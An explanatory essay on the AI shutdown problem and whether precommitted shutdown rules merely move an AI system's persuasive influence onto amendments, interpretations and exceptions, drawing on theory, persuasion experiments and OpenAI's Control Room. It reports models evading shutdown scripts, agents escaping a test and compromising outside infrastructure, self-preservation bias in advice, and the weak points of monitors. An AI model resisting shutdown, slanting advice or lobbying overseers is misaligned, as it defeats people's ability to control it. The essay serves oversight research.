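# How AI persuasion can shift from the shutdown decision to the rules that govern it

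## Shutdown, persuasion and rules fixed in advance

People who run an AI system need to be able to switch it off. This is trivial with most software, but it is a research problem with agents, because shutting an agent down usually ends progress on its goal. An agent is a program that takes many steps in pursuit of a goal and can act on the world outside the conversation. The shutdown problem is how to design a capable agent that shuts down when told to and does not try to influence whether it is told to. The agent's overseers are the people with authority to decide whether it keeps running, or to change the rules on that decision.

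An AI agent might persuade its overseers not to shut it down. One remedy is a precommitted shutdown rule, which lists in advance the events, called triggers, that require shutdown. It is an open question whether such a rule removes the agent's influence over its own shutdown or only redirects that influence toward the people who maintain the rule.

### Why an agent might work on its overseers

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to cause or prevent the button being pressed, and otherwise pursue goals competently. The button stands for any way of ordering a shutdown. The competence requirement makes the problem hard, since an agent that does nothing can easily meet the other two. Thornley's target is narrower than corrigibility, which Nate Soares and colleagues described in 2015. A corrigible agent also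 refrains from deceiving its programmers, repairs broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' power to correct it as it changes itself or builds other agents.

A little algebra shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose the overseers will press the button with probability *g* if the agent leaves them alone, and with some lower probability *f* if it interferes. Let *U* be the value, by the agent's own goals, of carrying on, and *P* the value of stopping. An agent that maximises expected value then gains (*g* − *f*) × (*U* − *P*) by interfering, which is positive whenever carrying on is worth more to it than stopping. A memo that lowers the chance of shutdown from 60% to 50% is worth a tenth of the difference between the two outcomes. Thornley's First Theorem gets to the same place from weaker assumptions, and his agent need not maximise expected value at all. The theorem does assume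 that interfering costs nothing and that the agent is indifferent to having interfered. (Words like "prefer" are shorthand here for how the agent acts.)

Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will rarely be indifferent to when it is shut down. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts, with six possible short runs and six possible long ones, in which it finds between zero and five facts. If its preferences are complete and consistent, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairings of a short run with a long one. In the other 30, it cares when it is shut down. A patient agent will also accept a modest loss to prevent shutdown. In one of Thornley's cases, the agent prefers 101 facts tomorrow to 50 facts today, so it gives up the 50 to prevent a shutdown and collect the 101.

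All of this applies to more than tampering with a switch. Thornley lists several ways an agent could keep a button unpressed, including misleading arguments, threats, promises and decoy buttons. Developers could train against each of these, but they would struggle to tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion to interfering or only a list of forbidden methods. Persuasion is especially difficult because an agent can avoid shutdown either by manipulating its user or by satisfying them, and only manipulation counts as resistance, as Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. An overseer reading a well-argued case for leaving the agent on may have no quick way to tell whether it is manipulative.

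Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the conclusions people draw from the theorems, though not the proofs, at least for the catastrophic cases that interest him. He argues that an agent that receives a shutdown request should think it more likely that continuing will end badly. An agent that gives any weight to human wishes has a further reason to comply, which Thornley's model leaves out. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when asked.

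The experiments are mixed too. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models, partway through a set of maths problems, that asking for another problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models found a way to continue between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced that to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. These 2025 models got round a script rather than a person, so the study is some evidence that agents will act to keep running, but no evidence about whether they can persuade anyone to let them. The incentive to avoid shutdown is well argued, but its strength in real systems is uncertain, and a shutdown rule protects against the possibility that it is strong.

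### Why obedience is not enough

An agent that always obeys shutdown requests can still escape human control. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) shows this with a future chatbot whose training rewards it for the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot first shapes the conversation, then either complies or doesn't once the person has or hasn't asked it to stop. Obedience concerns only the second step, and means that the agent shuts down with probability 1 if the person requests it. A chatbot can meet this condition perfectly and still run indefinitely by ensuring that the person never asks.

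Carey and Everitt therefore add a condition on the human, which they call vigilance. A person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever it is needed, that is, whenever

E[*U* | what the person knows] < E[*U* under shutdown | what the person knows],

where *U* is now the person's own utility and E the expected value. The expectation uses the agent's actual policy, including what it will go on to do. Someone whom the agent has talked into a false picture of its plans can fail the test, however carefully they weigh the matter. Ignorance, oddly, does not rule vigilance out, because a person who knows nothing can ask for shutdown every time. Better information lets them remain vigilant while stopping the agent less often. For overseers who want to get some use out of the agent, then, an instruction protects them only if they are informed and the agent has not manipulated them.

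An agent can also make itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant person has good reason to leave it on. Carey and Everitt close this loophole by requiring the agent to be cautious, meaning that shutting it down must never leave the person worse off, in expectation, than a neutral baseline of zero. An agent that is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious has non-negative expected value for the person. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and it obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution guarantees that stopping has an expected value of at least zero.

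The guarantee holds only if the overseer is certain to be vigilant. It applies only to a particular pairing of agent and overseer, so the same agent may be safe with one person and not with another. It also does not rule out manipulation that comes with benefits. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer and meanwhile manipulates people into giving it more computing power.

The condition that the human be informed is hard to meet even without deception. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models an AI that shares its user's goals exactly but sees different facts. In one example, the user wants some files deleted and knows which version of the operating system is running, while the AI knows which version the deletion code suits. If the AI always waits for permission, the pair's expected payoff is at most 1. If it runs the older type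 of code without asking and waits only with the newer type, the expected payoff rises to 7/4. The well-meaning AI does better by sometimes acting without permission because it knows something the human does not. The model assumes a perfectly rational human and a single decision, and real overseers may well be at a greater disadvantage. An agent that has spent a month working on a company's code will usually know more about what it did there than the people who must judge it.

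### Discretion and precommitment

Overseers can decide about shutdown case by case. This discretion lets them consider facts nobody foresaw, including the harm that stopping might do. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, gives the example of process plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the release that the operators want to prevent. People with discretion can notice this and wait. But they decide while the agent is running, often on evidence it has supplied, and when it has most to gain from a favourable answer. Perez also reports that people who monitor a process that rarely needs them become less attentive, and that automation bias leads them to defer to a machine even when it is wrong.

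A rule fixed in advance gives up that flexibility for speed and predictability. It will sometimes stop an agent that was doing no harm, and it will miss harmful events that nobody thought to include. But the overseers weigh the tradeoffs before there is an incident to explain away or a deadline that depends on the answer.

Fixing rules in advance is an old idea in the study of self-control. Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, describes people who decide what to eat at breakfast, when food tempts them least, and others who have their jaws wired shut. Each behaves like two people competing for control, and the one with the long view has to make the choice while in charge. The usual example is Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before his ship came within earshot of the Sirens. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to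 trust, and anyone who has to enforce such a commitment could fairly ask the same. The comparison fits a company less well in one respect, because a shutdown rule binds people other than those who wrote it, such as future overseers, new managers and whoever is on duty. The political theorist Jon Elster once treated constitutions as societies binding themselves, but in the preface to his own *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he moves towards the view that in politics people mostly try to bind others. He adds that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears.

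A rule that requires shutdown whenever a specified trigger occurs seems to take persuasion out of the decision. Overseers with discretion ask whether it would be better to let the agent carry on, and almost any consideration bears on that. Under the rule, they ask only whether the trigger has occurred. An agent may have an excellent argument that its work is valuable, that the incident was minor and that stopping now would be wasteful, but the argument is irrelevant to that question. Carey and Everitt do not discuss such rules, but in their terms the request for shutdown now follows from the trigger rather than from anyone's judgement on the day. The overseers have to be vigilant when they write the rule, but not again at every incident, provided the trigger picks out the cases in which stopping is better.

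AI companies already commit to set responses if their models reach certain capability thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these if-then commitments. They mostly concern safeguards and release, but Perez finds no frontier developer's framework that provides for halting a model already running. Shutdown rules fixed in advance are still largely a proposal.

### The parts of a rule

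In a hypothetical example of the proposal, a company runs an AI agent that maintains software and has the passwords it needs to fix bugs and install updates. Under the company's rule, if the agent is confirmed to have accessed an outside system without authorisation, the company must stop it within 24 hours and keep it stopped until a review ends. A nine-member panel can change the rule. Any rule of this sort has five parts, and the company had to specify each one.

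| Part | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event requires shutdown | Unauthorised access to an outside system |
| Measurement | How people establish that the event happened | An investigation by the security team, ending in confirmation |
| Required action | What must happen, how soon and for how long | Stop within 24 hours; stay stopped until the review ends |
| Person who applies it | Who compares the facts with the text and gives the order | The safety officer on duty |
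| Procedure for changing it | Who may alter the text, and how | A decision of the nine-member panel |

In his own framework for stopping a machine, Perez asks what people can technically interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. His four headings do not include the procedure for changing the shutdown rule, which may matter as much as any of them when the agent is persuasive.

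The trigger should be kept distinct from its measurement, though the two are easy to confuse. Perez recounts a real case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test onto the open internet and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Under the invented company's rule, the 24-hour clock would not have started until OpenAI confirmed the trigger event, days after it happened.

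Suppose the software agent has got into a supplier's server, and some of the people involved want to keep it running. They can do this in three ways without anyone breaking the rule's procedures or touching the off-switch.

An **amendment** changes the text of the rule for all later cases. For example, the panel might replace "any confirmed unauthorised access" with "any confirmed unauthorised access that causes damage". A break-in that causes no damage would then no longer require a shutdown, whichever agent commits it.

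An **interpretation** is a decision about what the rule's unchanged text means or whether it covers the facts. For example, suppose the agent logged in with an old password that the supplier forgot to cancel. The safety officer concludes that a working password counts as authorisation, so the trigger has not occurred.

An **exception** is a decision not to apply the rule in one case, even though its trigger has admittedly occurred. For example, everyone agrees that the agent broke in, but the panel lets it continue this once because it is halfway through repairing a serious security hole.

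All three are loosenings, meaning changes that make shutdown less likely. An amendment or an interpretation can also be a tightening, which makes shutdown more likely. For example, the panel could cut the 24 hours to one, or the officer could decide that a contractor's laptop counts as an outside system. An exception to a rule that requires shutdown can only loosen it. In all three cases above, the agent may be ready to stop as soon as anyone gives the order.

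## The argument that a fixed rule moves the influence elsewhere

The company in the example adopted its rule to keep the agent's arguments out of the shutdown decision. Amendments, interpretations and exceptions give the same arguments three ways back in. The displacement argument generalises from this. It holds that a precommitted rule moves a persuasive system's influence from the shutdown decision to the handling of the rule. It has five premises:

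1. The system favours its own continued operation, or behaves as if it did.
2. What it says can change its overseers' judgments.
3. A precommitted rule removes most of that influence at the moment of decision.
4. No workable rule does without people who amend it, interpret it and make exceptions to it.
5. Influence goes to the easiest point that remains.

If all five premises hold, a company with a shutdown rule should expect arguments for keeping an agent running to appear in discussions of the rule. The premises do not determine how many shutdowns this would prevent, because influence could move as premise 5 predicts and still fall by nine tenths in the process. Premise 2 can be tested in persuasion experiments, and the rest of the argument can assume it for now. Nobody seems to have tested the whole argument on an AI system, so the evidence on premise 5 comes from elections and criminal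 courts.

### Favouring continuation without wanting it

Premise 1 does not require an AI system to want anything, because the displacement argument needs only shutdown-avoiding behavior. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which tries to change how a small model responds to shutdown, has the model choose between KEEP and STOP in invented scenarios. The paper counts KEEP as shutdown avoidance within the test, but not as evidence of a self-preservation motive or intention.

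One-sided advice can have the same effect as lobbying. Suppose the panel asks the software agent for a summary of the break-in. The agent was rewarded in training for finishing repairs, so it writes a page about the repairs a shutdown would interrupt and two lines about the supplier's server. Every sentence is true, and the agent has no stake in the outcome. But the summary gives the panel a more favorable picture than an even-handed one would, which makes the panel more likely to grant an exception.

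*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test by Migliarini and colleagues that detects this kind of slant. A model judges a proposed software upgrade, sometimes in the role of the system already in use and sometimes as the candidate to replace it. Models with the bias make up costs of switching when they are the ones facing replacement, and dismiss equivalent costs when they are the candidate. An impartial judge would treat those costs alike in both roles, so the inconsistency reveals the bias without anyone having to establish a motive. Judging an upgrade is also closer to the advice an overseer might ask for than getting around a shutdown script is.

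Slanted advice could come from a second system too. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* mentions work by Potter and colleagues (2026), who study cases in which models act to preserve another model. A company that asks a different AI for a neutral opinion on its agent might not get one.

Most of these tests concern an imminent stop or replacement. A system that merely tends to finish its current task has some reason to favour an exception tonight but hardly any to favour an amendment that takes effect next quarter, though Thornley's patient agents would favour both. So the present evidence for premise 1 supports a shift towards exceptions and interpretations better than a shift towards amendments. However, anyone might ask an agent to comment on a draft amendment, and the agent's bias could well affect its comments.

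### What a rule takes out of the decision

Premise 3 resembles an argument in the economics of organisations. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity*, analyse the losses a firm suffers when its members try to sway its decision-makers. Members spend time lobbying that they could have spent working, and decisions get worse, either because the lobbying succeeds or because of the convoluted steps the firm takes to prevent it. Managers can't simply stop listening, because the people with a stake in a decision often know the most about it. Overseers are in the same position with an agent that knows its own work better than they do.

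One remedy is to give the decision maker less discretion. If a firm assigns shifts by seniority, for instance, employees have no reason to lobby the manager for better ones. Milgrom (1987), in *Employment contracts, influence activities and efficient organization design*, argues that efficient organisations limit discretion in this way. Powell, in *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, discusses Milgrom and Roberts's earlier result that rigid practices which look wasteful can be the best choice once the firm accounts for the lobbying they prevent. He also explores what follows if complex decisions are more open to influence than simple ones. Whether to stop an agent after an ambiguous incident is a very complex decision, and checking whether a listed event occurred is usually simpler.

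These theoretical models show that a rule can be worth its rigidity, but they don't measure how much influence it removes. Milgrom also argues that limiting discretion makes most sense when a decision has large effects on who gets what but otherwise matters little to the organisation. Shift assignments fit that description. A shutdown decision meets only the first condition, because it matters a great deal to the company, for which a mistaken stop and a missed one can both be expensive. The company therefore has good reason to keep some way of reconsidering, which is part of the case for premise 4.

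### Adding up the routes

Some invented numbers show how a rule could remove nearly all the influence at the moment of decision and still change very little. Suppose that under discretion, persuasion averts 30% of the shutdowns that ought to happen. Under a rule, the chance is only 2% at the decision itself, but there is also a 5% chance of averting the shutdown by amendment, 10% by interpretation and 15% by exception. If the four chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

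1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 0.29.

The company has cut persuasion at the decision from 30% to 2%, but the total has fallen only from 30% to 29%. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the company then restricts exceptions.

| Chance of averting a due shutdown (illustrative) | Discretion | Rule | Exceptions restricted | Effort moves to interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the decision | 30% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
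| By amendment | – | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| By interpretation | – | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| By exception | – | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| By any route | 30% | 29% | 18% | 27% |

If nothing else changes, restricting exceptions brings the total down to 18%. If the effort that went into exceptions goes into interpretation instead and doubles its chance of success, the total rises to 27%, and the company loses more than four fifths of what it gained. Interpretation's chance of success would have to reach about 22% to cancel the gain completely.

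The 29% does not depend on premise 5, since no influence moves in that column. The rule has several openings, and the small chances attached to each add up. Premise 5 matters only in the last column, where closing one opening makes another more dangerous. Someone who doubts that influence moves can therefore still worry about the number of openings.

The total also depends on whether the routes are independent. If an argument that fails on one route always fails on the others, perhaps because the same people handle all of them, the total could be as low as 15%, the chance for exceptions alone. If no two routes would ever avert the same shutdown, the total is the sum of the chances, 32%. The result also depends heavily on the starting values. With chances of 2%, 1%, 3% and 2%, the total would be about 8%, and the rule would be a great success. A company can't get these numbers from the displacement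 argument, but the argument is a reason to estimate them for its own procedures.

### Where influence went in elections and courts

Lawyers and criminologists have argued about premise 5 for decades. They call the idea "hydraulics", after a fluid that goes down in one place and comes up in another.

The best-known case for this argument comes from American campaign finance. In 1974 Congress limited both contributions to candidates and spending by them. Two years later, in *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court upheld the contribution limits and struck down the spending limits. Candidates could now spend as much as they liked but could accept money only in small amounts. *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (Issacharoff and Karlan, 1999) compares this to letting a starving man visit a buffet as often as he likes, but only with a thimble-sized spoon. Candidates spent increasing amounts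 of time raising funds, and large donors looked for other outlets. After new contribution limits took effect in Wisconsin in 1994, spending by independent groups there rose dramatically. In 1998 one of the state's senators, Russell Feingold, voluntarily kept to a tight budget and began to fall in the polls. Heavy advertising by his national party and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, helped him keep his seat.

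Issacharoff and Karlan argue that if money decides elections, people with money will go on using it whatever the regulations. Premise 5 is similarly conditional on premise 2, because a system whose arguments persuade nobody has no influence to move. They also worry that pushing money from candidates to independent groups could make politics less accountable than it was before the reform. A candidate has to take positions on many issues and appeal to a broad public, while an independent group can concentrate on a single issue and answers to hardly anyone. Shutdown rules could have a similar effect. A rule that bars a panel from hearing a persuasive memo may send the memo to a tired duty officer's phone, where it does more harm than it would in front of a panel that keeps minutes.

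This argument rests on examples, and one of them is evidence against it. In 1998, Minnesota had strong spending limits, publicly funded debates and no independent spending. Its voters elected Jesse Ventura, a third-party candidate and former professional wrestler, as governor. Issacharoff and Karlan present this as a warning to well-funded groups about what happens when they don't move their money elsewhere. But the money didn't move, at least for one election. Issacharoff and Karlan add that donors are reluctant to campaign independently because doing so can irritate the candidate they support. When the drawbacks of moving influence are large enough, people may not bother.

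Criminal sentencing provides a more systematic test. From 1980, guidelines in Minnesota told judges fairly precisely what sentence to give, based on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record. They placed no limits on prosecutors, who decide what to charge and what to concede in a plea bargain. If discretion simply moves, it should have moved to them. Miethe (1987), in *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing*, compared 1,273 convicted felons from two years before the guidelines with 1,369 from the first eighteen months under them and 1,738 from the year after that, all from the same eight counties. He reasoned that a shift to prosecutors would show up as more bargaining, and above all as bargains that depended more on a person's sex, race, job or marital status, since the guidelines were meant to stop such differences.

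Neither change appeared to any great extent. The share of felons who got some kind of bargain fell from 76% to 65% and then rose to 75%. Dismissals of charges rose from 33% to 39% over the whole period, but reductions fell from 13% to 8%. Bargains did not generally come to depend more on who the offender was, although unemployed people became less likely than others to get a concession on their sentence. Miethe concludes that displacement is "not inevitable". He suggests that prosecutors held back because they worked with judges and defence lawyers every day, because some offices had informal policies on bargaining, and because they may have expected to be the next target of regulation.

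His main test was about fairness, though, and prosecutors could have gained power over sentences without using it less fairly. Two later studies looked at Washington, D.C., which also adopted guidelines. *Displaced Discretion* (Vance and Oleson) found some changes in charge bargaining, most of them not statistically significant. *Weighing the Value of the Bargain* (Vance, Bushway and colleagues, 2019) then estimated how much time each bargain took off a sentence, using 266 sentences from before the guidelines and 263 from after. Bargains were no more common than before, but they took slightly more time off sentences. A company that only counts its exceptions could similarly miss displacement if the number holds steady while each exception lets the agent run for longer.

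The donors wanted something and were willing to pay for it, while Minnesota's prosecutors gained discretion without any new reason to use it. A system that favours continuing is more like the donors, and the overseers who handle the rule are more like the prosecutors, so Miethe's informal checks might restrain them too. An officer who has to explain an exception to colleagues may grant fewer of them. This is an inference from people to AI systems and the people around them, but it suggests treating premise 5 as a tendency that an organisation can resist. In the illustrative table, if restricting exceptions raised interpretation only from 10% to 12%, the total would be about 20%, and the company would keep most of its gain.

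### Rarer, more general and more public

Influence may weaken considerably when it moves from individual decisions to the rule. Rule changes come up less often than decisions about particular incidents, and they have to make sense for every agent the rule covers. To exempt harmless break-ins, the panel has to consider all future break-ins, including those by agents that nobody trusts yet. A memo about tonight's half-finished repair has little to do with that. Anyone with access can also compare the rule before and after an amendment, whereas a private judgment that an incident was minor may leave no trace.

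How much rarity helps depends on how often people reopen the rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten shutdowns fall due over some period. Under discretion, with a 30% chance each time, persuasion averts three of them on average. If the panel instead considers amendments only once, at the start, with a 5% chance of a loosening that cancels all ten, amendments avert half a shutdown on average. But if every incident reopens the rule, with a 5% chance each time of a loosening that covers that incident and all later ones, the average rises to about 2.4. A company could therefore lose most of the benefit by reviewing its rule after every incident, which is when people will want to review it. The averages also don't show that one successful amendment can cancel a whole run of shutdowns.

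This objection is strong against amendments but weak against exceptions, which can come up as often as incidents do, concern a single case, and may take only a phone call to grant. Interpretations fall in between because they start with one set of facts but can become precedents for others. If premise 5 is even roughly right, a system's influence will tend to end up in the handling of individual cases, where there is least reason to expect it to shrink.

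### A stop that nobody has to order

A more radical reply to the displacement argument is to remove people from the shutdown decision. If a machine detects the trigger and cuts the agent off, the agent has nobody left to persuade. OpenAI took a step towards this on 9 November 2026, when it introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping models across its research infrastructure.

Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* how Control Room stops a research job. Control Room gives every job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone or something has ordered a stop, the job gets no further output from any model. This takes at most 35 seconds, because the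 engines store permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers keep changing the code of individual experiments, which makes that code a poor place for a critical safeguard.

In frontier training runs, a second AI model monitors everything the first one does and can signal Control Room to stop the job if the problem is serious enough, without a person giving the order, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. If Control Room breaks down or someone disables it, the engines refuse every request until it is working again, so persuading an operator to switch it off would stop the models instead of freeing them from its control. OpenAI also checks continuously for engines that someone has started without Control Room.

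The objection has some force, because when the monitor acts alone, no overseer has to be brave or alert at the moment of decision. But the 35 seconds start only when the order arrives, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that someone or something must still decide to give it. An incident in September 2026 shows how long that can take. An agent in training used a gap in its network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The automatic stop that OpenAI expected did not happen, and staff were confused about whether the run should stop. Diario TI reports that they ended it by hand two and a half hours later, so a faster switch would have saved very little of that time.

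Several human decisions remain around such a switch, and they closely match the three routes. Someone has to approve the safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough, which OpenAI requires for any research job in which a model acts as an agent. Someone also has to decide how serious a problem must be before the monitor stops a job, and changing that threshold effectively amends the rule. People also interpret alarms. In its rule for monitoring powerful models with tools, OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. This burden of proof is sensible because doubt leads to a pause, but it also gives anyone with a convincing account of why the alarm is false half an hour to present it.

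Sometimes the person who decides whether a model continues is the one who most wants it to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that employees used on long tasks. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue after looking into the alarm and finding it false. A user who has waited all day for a result has a reason to conclude that the alarm was false. The monitor is also a model, so the output it reads could in principle persuade it, although the accounts of Control Room give no evidence that this has happened.

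People also decide what happens after a stop. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers a design in which an AI shuts down without anyone ordering it to. The AI's main goal is to be shut down, and it works inside a deliberately weak enclosure with an off-switch just outside. An AI capable enough to be dangerous would break out and switch itself off. Conitzer asks whether its owners would then turn it back on and make the enclosure a little stronger. He argues that if they did so without first studying what had happened, the safeguard would have been pointless. He sees the same weakness in other approaches that shut an AI down after a worrying sign. A restart can still be reasonable. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause, having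 disconnected the models from the internet.

A company could remove these decisions too by forbidding anyone to review an alarm, change the monitor's threshold or restart a stopped job, but then it could not correct the monitor's mistakes. A laboratory that runs ten thousand jobs a day, with a monitor that wrongly flags one in a thousand, would lose ten sound jobs daily. OpenAI has published no figures on false alarms or on how often it has used Control Room, as CIOL notes, so the number of sound jobs that would actually be lost is unknown.

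Premise 4 therefore depends on what counts as workable. Stopping a research run by mistake mostly wastes time and computing power, so a company may be able to stop it first and debate the decision afterwards. Stopping an agent halfway through repairing a hospital's software could do more harm. Control Room covers only research, where automatic stops are easiest to tolerate. OpenAI says it can also withdraw models quickly from its services for outside customers, but Diario TI found no figures for how long that takes.

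## How well AI systems persuade, and whether that reaches overseers

Premise 2 of the displacement argument is that what a system says can change its overseers' judgments. There is good evidence that AI systems can change ordinary people's minds about politics and conspiracy theories, but very little evidence about overseers.

A system could influence overseers in three ways. It could argue directly, such as by emailing the panel to ask for time to finish a repair. It could select the evidence and draft the documents, so that the panel reads a report mostly about the repair. Or people could become attached to the system and defend it without prompting. Most of the experiments test direct argument.

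### Direct argument

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. Those in the treatment group then discussed a statement with a language model instructed to persuade them, for nine minutes on average, and afterwards everyone rated the statement again. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group.

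The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. When told to stress facts and evidence, they shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. But when that GPT-4o version was told to stress facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product, since telling a model to make facts up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

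In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with competitive debaters and professional canvassers. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether the other side was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved opinion by 5.9 points less than the AI. The AI also did better than the canvassers at fundraising. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised it by 21p.

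Much of the AI's lead seems to have come from how fast it could write. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar length and pace, it lost its lead over debaters who had practised against it. A company could similarly limit how much an agent may submit to the panel, but the panel would still face an advocate about as good as a champion debater.

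Even a shift of a few points on a 100-point scale could change a panel's decision. After talking to the AI, 48% of the people who began by opposing its position ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. If a nine-member panel stands at five to four against loosening the rules, one member changing sides would reverse the outcome.

Warning people that an AI will try to persuade them seems to protect them less than one might hope. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied conversations in which an AI argues against a conspiracy theory that the participant believes. In two experiments with 2,193 American adults, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI remained effective when participants knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds. It also remained effective when told to inform rather than persuade,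 so a system can change people's minds without aiming to. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was told to persuade without facts and reasoning.

A single message that responded to the participant's own reasons also worked, which suggests that a memo may be no safer than a chat. In the political experiments, however, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. The messages and topics differ too much to say which result a memo to a panel would resemble.

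People may be harder to persuade if they suspect bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that participants were less likely to call a model persuasive if researchers had led them to see it as politically biased. An overseer who knows that an agent favours its own continued operation might similarly discount its arguments.

The AI in the conspiracy experiments usually argued for true claims, which an agent arguing for looser rules may not do. This difference offers limited reassurance, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

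### How much of the effect lasts

An overseer who changes their mind because of a conversation may later change it back. The experiments give very different estimates of how much of the effect lasts.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the most durable result. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes. Their belief fell by 16.8 points more than a control group's in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, the effect had not faded significantly after ten days or after two months.

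These figures come from the original article, which had errors. In 2026 the journal *Science* issued a warning, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the reduction remained two months later. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

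Changes in political opinions were less durable. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

| What the persuader tried to change | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
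|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy beliefs, by AI (Costello and colleagues, 2024) | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Political opinions, by AI (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Political opinions, by AI (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Political opinions, by humans (same experiments) | 5–10 months | 5% |
| Donations, by AI or humans (same experiments) | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

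One possible explanation is that a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and someone who learns that a key piece of evidence for it is false may remember that. Opinions on policy depend more on which considerations people have in mind, and people often encounter new ones. If this is right, a delay would weaken an appeal to the value of a repair more than it would weaken a convincing but false account of a break-in.

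The percentages could be misleadingly high or low. Participants usually had a few short conversations at most, while an agent that works for a company can repeat its case every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition sustains or compounds the effect. Fading also doesn't reverse a decision already made. For example, if an officer grants an exception at midnight and regrets it in the morning, the agent has still run overnight.

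### Appeals against replacement

All the models in these experiments had instructions about what to say. Whether a model would argue for its own interests is a separate question, and some of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *System Card* (2025) describes the safety tests it ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 before release. In one group of tests, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair.

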